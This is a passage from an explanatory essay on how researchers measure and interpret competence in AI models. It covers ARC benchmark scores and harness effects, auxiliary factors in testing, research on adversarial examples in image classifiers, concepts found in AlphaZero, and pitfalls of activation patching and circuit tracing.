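Mondorf and colleagues also looked at Qwen's internal activity while it read the examples. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts. The researchers haven't shown that the model relies on this grouping to solve the puzzles. If it does, it organises its solutions by operation rather than by the concepts people used to write the test, and a score for a concept such as "inside and outside" may not measure a single ability in the model.

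Models have already passed the average person on the original ARC. People average 64% on its public test set, and a preview version of o3 scored 76–88% on a different set of puzzles. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ARC puzzles with punctuation marks in place of the usual digits. Its score fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the original ARC, and from about 23% to 13–17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Stronger models have scored higher in 2026, but the drop is informative because the symbols are supposed to be arbitrary.

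Beger and colleagues think the model had adapted to the usual digits in training and may have been using their numerical properties. Unfamiliar rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, because it would remove any useful numerical coincidences but leave the grids just as easy to read.

### Failing with the concept

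Beger and colleagues also gave the models the puzzles as pictures, and there the scores understated, rather than overstated, how often the models found the intended rule. With code to help, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them. Gemini got 5.8% right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so they could find the rule but fail to apply it correctly.

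Millière and Rathkopf call the obstacles in such cases auxiliary factors. The problem is familiar from animal psychology. An animal that looks in a mirror and ignores a mark on its body may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not care about the mark. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor for language models.

Task demands are things that a test requires besides the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences, such as "every child has studied", from ungrammatical ones, such as "every child have studied". They either showed a model both sentences and had it reply with 1 or 2, or compared the probabilities it gave to each sentence. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Judging a sentence explicitly is a different skill from being sensitive to its grammar. This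 is also true of people, most of whom speak a language correctly long before they can explain its grammar. The paper's title refers to smaller models, so this demand may matter less for the large models of 2026.

A model can lose marks for how it formats an answer, even when the answer is right. Without code, Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2% of the ConceptARC grids right under the official marking, but 72.5% when Beger and colleagues also accepted correct grids with the wrong brackets or separators. The human average is 73%, so Claude was well below it under the official marking and about level with it under the more lenient one.

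A test can also place different demands on the groups being compared. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The dogs that the girl who the teachers like feeds are hungry", in which verbs have to agree with distant nouns. People did better than language models on the hardest of these, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, and the models did as well as people or better.

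The examples in the prompt could have taught the models the grammar, but the people had practised too. If practice creates the competence in models, it may also have created it in people, and the original comparison was unfair either way. The models also succeeded on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced, which makes it less likely that they were copying a pattern from the prompt.

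The second kind of auxiliary factor is a limit on computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model that can pass its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. One test question was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes, the model favoured "jars" as the answer. After more passes, it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. The model's weights and the question stayed the same, and it wrote no intermediate steps. Its scores on whole sets of reasoning questions also rose with more passes.

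When people get time to think during a test, giving a model extra computation is easy to defend as fair. The amount has to be limited, because a system that needs a thousand years to solve a problem can't solve it in any sense that matters to the person waiting.

Mechanisms in a model can also interfere with each other. The clearest case is the half-trained network for modular addition, where memorised answers overrode a general method that already worked.

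### The letter-string dispute

It isn't always clear whether an obstacle to doing well on a test is separate from the competence being tested. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did as well as people on analogies between strings of letters. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.

Lewis and Mitchell then tried the same kind of problem with a scrambled alphabet. Suppose the alphabet runs D K A Q T M Z P. If D K A changes to D K T, then Q T M should change to Q T P, because T comes two places after A and P comes two places after M. People coped with scrambled alphabets, but the models' scores fell. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy and depended on the familiar alphabet.

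Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which language models did badly unless they could run code. If so, the models may have correctly inferred that the last letter moves forward two places and then miscounted. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page, which makes counting easier for them.

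The reply is plausible, but it depends on what the test was meant to measure. If analogical reasoning means seeing that two changes are alike, counting is a separate skill, but if it means applying a relation to unfamiliar material, finding the next letter in a new order is part of the task. Lewis and Mitchell chose the scrambled alphabet because it was unfamiliar, so they have some reason to object if the unfamiliar part is excluded. Both sides were discussing models from 2024 or earlier. Better counting in newer models wouldn't settle what the older ones could do, but it would make the question easier to test.

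### When "auxiliary" is an excuse

Someone determined to defend a model can always define the competence more narrowly. If the model gets a long multiplication wrong, the defender can call the final addition auxiliary and the single-digit products a matter of memory. Once both are excluded, no mistake could count against the model's ability to multiply.

Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions make it somewhat harder to excuse a model's failure by blaming a factor other than a lack of competence. The factor has to lower performance, and it has to be conceptually independent of the competence. Researchers can test the first condition, but people can argue about the second indefinitely. Anyone who blames a factor should therefore commit to a definition of the competence before seeing the results, and accept some outcome as a refutation.

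For the letter strings, the test could start by measuring counting alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 90% of problems with the ordinary alphabet and 40% with a scrambled one. The researchers ask it only which letter comes two places after another in the scrambled alphabet:

| Counting questions correct | Score expected if counting is the only obstacle | Actual score | Shortfall left to explain |
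|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.90 × 0.45 = 41% | 40% | about 1 point |
| 95% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 86% | 40% | about 46 points |

If the model gets 95% of the counting questions right, difficulty with counting can't explain its failures on the analogies, assuming that counting is no harder inside an analogy than by itself. Researchers could check that assumption by numbering the letters of the scrambled alphabet in the prompt, which makes counting easy without showing that the last letter should move two places. If the model's score on the analogies stays near 40%, the defender should give up the explanation.

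Tests that provide a numbered alphabet also need a control. If the numbers improved the scores of a model that couldn't solve analogies even in the ordinary alphabet, they would be doing more than removing an obstacle.

### One model under two harnesses

The same question arose in September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of ARC, places the solver in unfamiliar games whose rules it has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

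TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

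If the competence is working out the rules of a new game, losing one's train of thought between moves looks like an auxiliary factor. A person who plays the same games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so the adapter arguably makes the conditions more alike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also gave this explanation in July, before Astra's result, when it attributed Sol's low score to a harness that didn't retain its reasoning or condense long conversations. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its own models, but it named the factor and the remedy, and ARC Prize's runs with Astra could have shown that the remedy made no difference.

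Sol is also a rough control. If the score OpenAI tripled was close to 7.8%, Sol reached only about 23% with similar help. A harness that supplied the solutions would have raised Sol's score much further. So most of the difference between Sol and Astra probably comes from the models, while the 37 points between Astra's two scores come from the harness.

The lower score still measures a useful skill, the ability to choose which facts to write down for later. A company whose product passes a model only its own notes should expect results closer to 62.7%. But Astra could work out the rules of most of the remaining games once it kept its train of thought, so the lower score doesn't show that it lacks that ability.

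## How researchers can recognise an unfamiliar mechanism

A test score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. People who hold any of the three views of competence eventually need to know how it reached them, if only to decide which inputs to test next.

Researchers tend to look for concepts they already have, so they may miss a competence. For example, linear probes for black and white discs failed to detect an Othello board that the network had stored as "mine" and "yours". Researchers may also report a familiar mechanism that the model doesn't use.

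### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. In a well-known example, a classifier recognised a panda but labelled the altered picture a gibbon. Many researchers regarded such pictures, called adversarial examples, as evidence of flaws in the classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued instead that the alterations exploit patterns that help to classify pictures correctly, even though people can't see them.

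Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with *y* = 1 for dogs and *y* = −1 for cats. A feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after the most damaging small change to each picture.

In an invented example, a feature for ear shape is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a small change to the picture can shift it by at most 0.1. In the worst case, *y* × *f*(*x*) is still 0.9. A second feature, for a faint texture, is 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, but a small change can shift it by up to 2. This feature helps on ordinary pictures, but in the worst case the product is −1.5 and the feature indicates the wrong animal.

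Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify pictures:

1. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
2. They chose a target label for each training picture and altered the picture slightly until the classifier gave it that label.
3. They replaced the original label with the target. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. A photograph that still showed a dog might have the label "frog".
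4. They trained a new classifier on this collection alone, then tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
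| Altered, target label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every training picture of a dog is labelled "frog", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will call an ordinary dog a frog. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must often have followed the invisible patterns when the visible shapes led to a wrong answer.

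Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favour visible features, such as a tail, over equally predictive patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Researchers who looked only for tails and ears would miss some of the patterns the model uses.

### Real regularities and artefacts

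Eric Wallace objected that the second classifier had learned indirectly from the first, which had trained on correct labels and could have passed on its knowledge through the alterations. Buckner recounts in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the knowledge could only have passed through the non-robust features.

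Buckner thinks both sides overlooked the possibility that the invisible patterns are artefacts. Critics had taken them for random noise, and defenders for real regularities in the data. An artefact is a systematic pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. Another example is the Doppler effect, which makes the pitch of a train's horn seem to drop as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure speed.

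Another of Buckner's examples is closer to what happens in a neural network. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the total overshoots. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heartbeat recording, it could help someone find the rhythm but seriously mislead someone who needs the voltage to adjust a pacemaker.

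A pattern may be real even if people can't see it. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, so these animals can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that people can't.

Researchers can show that a pattern is an artefact by tracing it to a design choice and checking that it disappears when they change that choice. They did this with the checkerboard textures in early computer-generated pictures, which came from the way networks enlarged an image. To show that a pattern is real, Buckner recommends triangulation, a sociologists' term for studying the same question with several very different methods. If the pattern appears every time, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. But he warns that researchers who don't know which choices produce which patterns won't know what to vary.

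### What later work has changed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect triangulated. They used networks trained on labelled pictures to make two collections, one containing robust features and the other non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on each collection in four ways, only one of which used labels, and measured how well these networks could be used to classify pictures. On one dataset, networks trained with labels kept 88% of their usual accuracy with robust features and 65% with non-robust ones. For networks trained to remove noise from pictures, the figures were 86% and 14%.

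"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" (Li et al., 2023) tested whether non-robust features, which are patterns that image classifiers use but people can't see, also help networks trained in other ways, such as by removing noise from images. The features were much less useful to those networks, and the paper concludes that they are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This is some evidence that the features are artefacts, but a pattern can really predict labels without helping to remove noise. Networks trained in other ways may also rely on different invisible patterns, which this test would not have found.

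Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found two kinds of adversarial example. They trained four extra copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If an altered picture changes the copies' answers too, the alteration has probably affected a pattern in the data. If it changes only the original's answer, they call it a bug. When the pictures were slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while those designed to fool only one network kept it 4% of the time and usually went back to the correct label. The smallest successful alterations were often bugs, and larger ones mostly used shared patterns.

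Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because networks trained on similar data can share an artefact. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show how this can happen. In superposition, the directions that represent different concepts overlap. If *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the activity of concept *j* and **v**<sub>*j*</sub> is its direction, the network reads that concept as

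*a*<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(**v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **v**<sub>*j*</sub>)

where the sum covers all the other concepts. Suppose that 30 unrelated concepts each overlap with *j* by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 raises the reading for *j* by 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6, without changing *j* at all. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many of the right concepts at once, so the overlap usually does little harm.

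In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack from the overlaps. A standard search program found attacks that closely matched it, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. As the networks' overlaps became more alike, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%. Based on toy models and an image classifier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as an addition to explanations based on the data. Their account doesn't obviously explain how Ilyas's second classifier could recognise ordinary pictures.

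Some of the patterns people can't see may also be less foreign than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

For judging competence, it matters more how far a pattern can be relied on than whether people can see it. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, measured this on five kinds of medical image. They compared classifiers that could use every feature with classifiers trained to rely mainly on robust ones, then repeated the test on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. These are the results for two of the five:

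| Images | Features used | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | All | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Mainly robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Eye scans | All | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Eye scans | Mainly robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

A classifier that used only non-robust features got 59.2% of the ordinary tissue slides right, compared with 11% for guessing. So these features add to a classifier's competence under familiar conditions and usually reduce it when conditions change. The chest images used to detect pneumonia were an exception, since robust features did not give the best results on corrupted versions. The images were also small and the corruptions artificial, so the figures may not apply to a hospital that buys a new scanner. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also cause a classifier to make errors on ordinary,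 unaltered pictures.

### Concepts people can learn from a machine

Chess allows another kind of triangulation, in which the second learner is a person. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; final version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked.

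They searched for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity and then filtered what they found:

1. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. By a method called convex optimisation, they found a direction **v** in its activity for which **v** · **z**<sub>preferred</sub> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>rejected</sub>, where **z** is the activity for each line. They treated such a direction as a possible concept.
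2. To check that a concept was new, they compared how well activity from AlphaZero's own games and activity from human games could reconstruct it. They kept concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better.
3. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

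Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that remained. They first solved positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

Four players are too few to show much, because if each was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. All of them received the teaching, so we can't tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style of puzzle. A comparison group that studied equally strong moves unrelated to the concepts would help. A grandmaster might also have found the right move by combining familiar ideas, without acquiring the concept that AlphaZero uses.

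If the gains are real, they are better evidence than agreement between two copies of a network. A human brain is so unlike AlphaZero that an idea which helps both is unlikely to be an artefact of AlphaZero's design. But the second filter removed any concept that the weaker version couldn't learn, so the researchers may have discarded concepts more foreign than the ones they kept. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play would also pass the first filter as new.

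### Changing behaviour through an unused pathway

Researchers can also find a mechanism that isn't there, even when they change the model's activity instead of only reading it. In activation patching, they sometimes replace only the part of the activity that lies along one direction they think represents a particular property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the output in the expected way by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

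A tiny network shows how. It receives a number *x* and outputs the same number, using three hidden units:

| Unit | Normal value | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | None |
| 2 | 0 | Adds twice its value |
| 3 | *x* | Adds its value |

The output comes entirely from unit 3. When the input is 2, the units are (2, 0, 2) and the output is 2 × 0 + 2 = 2. When the input is 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

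Suppose a researcher thinks that the network represents *x* as the sum of units 1 and 2. This sum is 2 for the first input and 5 for the second. To test this, she runs the network on 2 and patches the sum to 5. Patching along this direction changes both units equally, adding 1.5 to each. The units become (3.5, 1.5, 2) and the output is 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

Neither unit carries the input to the output, even though the test seems to confirm her idea. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 can affect the output, but it is always 0 in normal use. The patch worked only because it made unit 2 depend on unit 1. If she copies units 1 and 2 in full from the run on 5, she gets (5, 0, 2) and the output stays at 2. If she copies unit 3 instead, the output becomes 5.

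Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who patch a direction need further evidence that the model uses it, not that they should stop patching directions. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They thought the illusions Makelov's team had found in practice came from the way the team trained and tested its interventions.

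The reply is right that a direction can include a part with no effect and still be a good explanation. A model might represent a number in several units, only some of which influence the answer, and a direction that covers all of them would describe the representation well. Researchers can test whether the part with no effect matters by removing it from the direction and patching again. If the explanation is good, most of the patching effect should remain, whereas in the tiny network it disappears.

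### Two descriptions of one circuit

Even when a model does use the mechanism researchers have found, another method may describe it differently. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests this on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to complete the second date with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found neurons in this model that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

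Goodfire traced the same task with the kind of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also found features for larger numbers, but some didn't compare the two years. One of the most influential features promoted completions above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

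Goodfire also found a feature that nobody would have looked for. When the starting year was an odd number, the feature favoured even completions. In other texts, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "right or wrong". Goodfire takes it to represent opposition in general, with odd and even as one case.

The 2023 study by Hanna and colleagues might suggest that GPT-2 Small has a general method for comparing years, while Goodfire's results look more like a collection of special cases. The difference may come from the methods. Goodfire selected its features using only the prompt about 1711, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect separately, although features interact, and acknowledges that its measure of effect may not suit the replacement model.

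In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that researchers can find more than one explanation for a network's behaviour even when they make no mistakes. They studied networks small enough to check possible explanations exhaustively. Several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several different algorithms could pass the usual causal tests. Larger networks may have fewer explanations that pass, but we can't assume that the first one to pass is the only one.

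### What a claim should show

Researchers who say they have found an unfamiliar competence are claiming both that the model uses a certain mechanism and that the mechanism is good enough for the task.

To show that a model uses a proposed mechanism, researchers need to change the mechanism and get the predicted change in the output. The intervention should keep the model's activity within its usual range, because otherwise it may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Switching the mechanism off should also damage the behaviour, unless the researchers can identify a backup mechanism that takes over.

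The description should then make correct predictions about inputs that were not used to find it. This is especially important after a wide search. If researchers try 1,000 directions and each has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, about ten will pass. If they give those ten a second, independent test with the same 1% chance, they should expect only 0.1 false successes. A good description also predicts mistakes. For example, Wen and colleagues' theory predicted which carries a model would get wrong.

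To show that the mechanism is good enough, researchers need to test the model on inputs where the likely shortcuts fail. In Goodfire's task, a model that prefers numbers above 60 will do well when the war begins in 1711 but badly when it begins in 1790, because most numbers above 60 are then too small. Success across the late starting years would be much better evidence that the model compares the two dates.

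Finally, researchers should compare their description of the mechanism with alternative descriptions. If two descriptions make the same prediction for 99% of inputs, a random sample of 200 inputs will include only about two on which they differ, so it is better to choose such inputs deliberately. For addition in language models, these would be sums for which the Clock and a bag of heuristics predict different errors.

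Sometimes no input will distinguish between two descriptions of a mechanism because both are right. Millière and Rathkopf point out that every explanation of a mechanism is an idealisation, since it includes only some causes of behaviour and rests on the assumption that the others will stay stable or matter little. Two descriptions can include different causes, or the same ones in more or less detail. Researchers should therefore state the inputs for which they expect this assumption to hold, since the competence they claim may not extend beyond them.

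Familiar mechanisms, such as carrying the one, have to meet the same requirements. The concepts found in AlphaZero have no established names, and a skilled player might need many examples to grasp one. That makes them harder to describe and test, but it isn't evidence against them.
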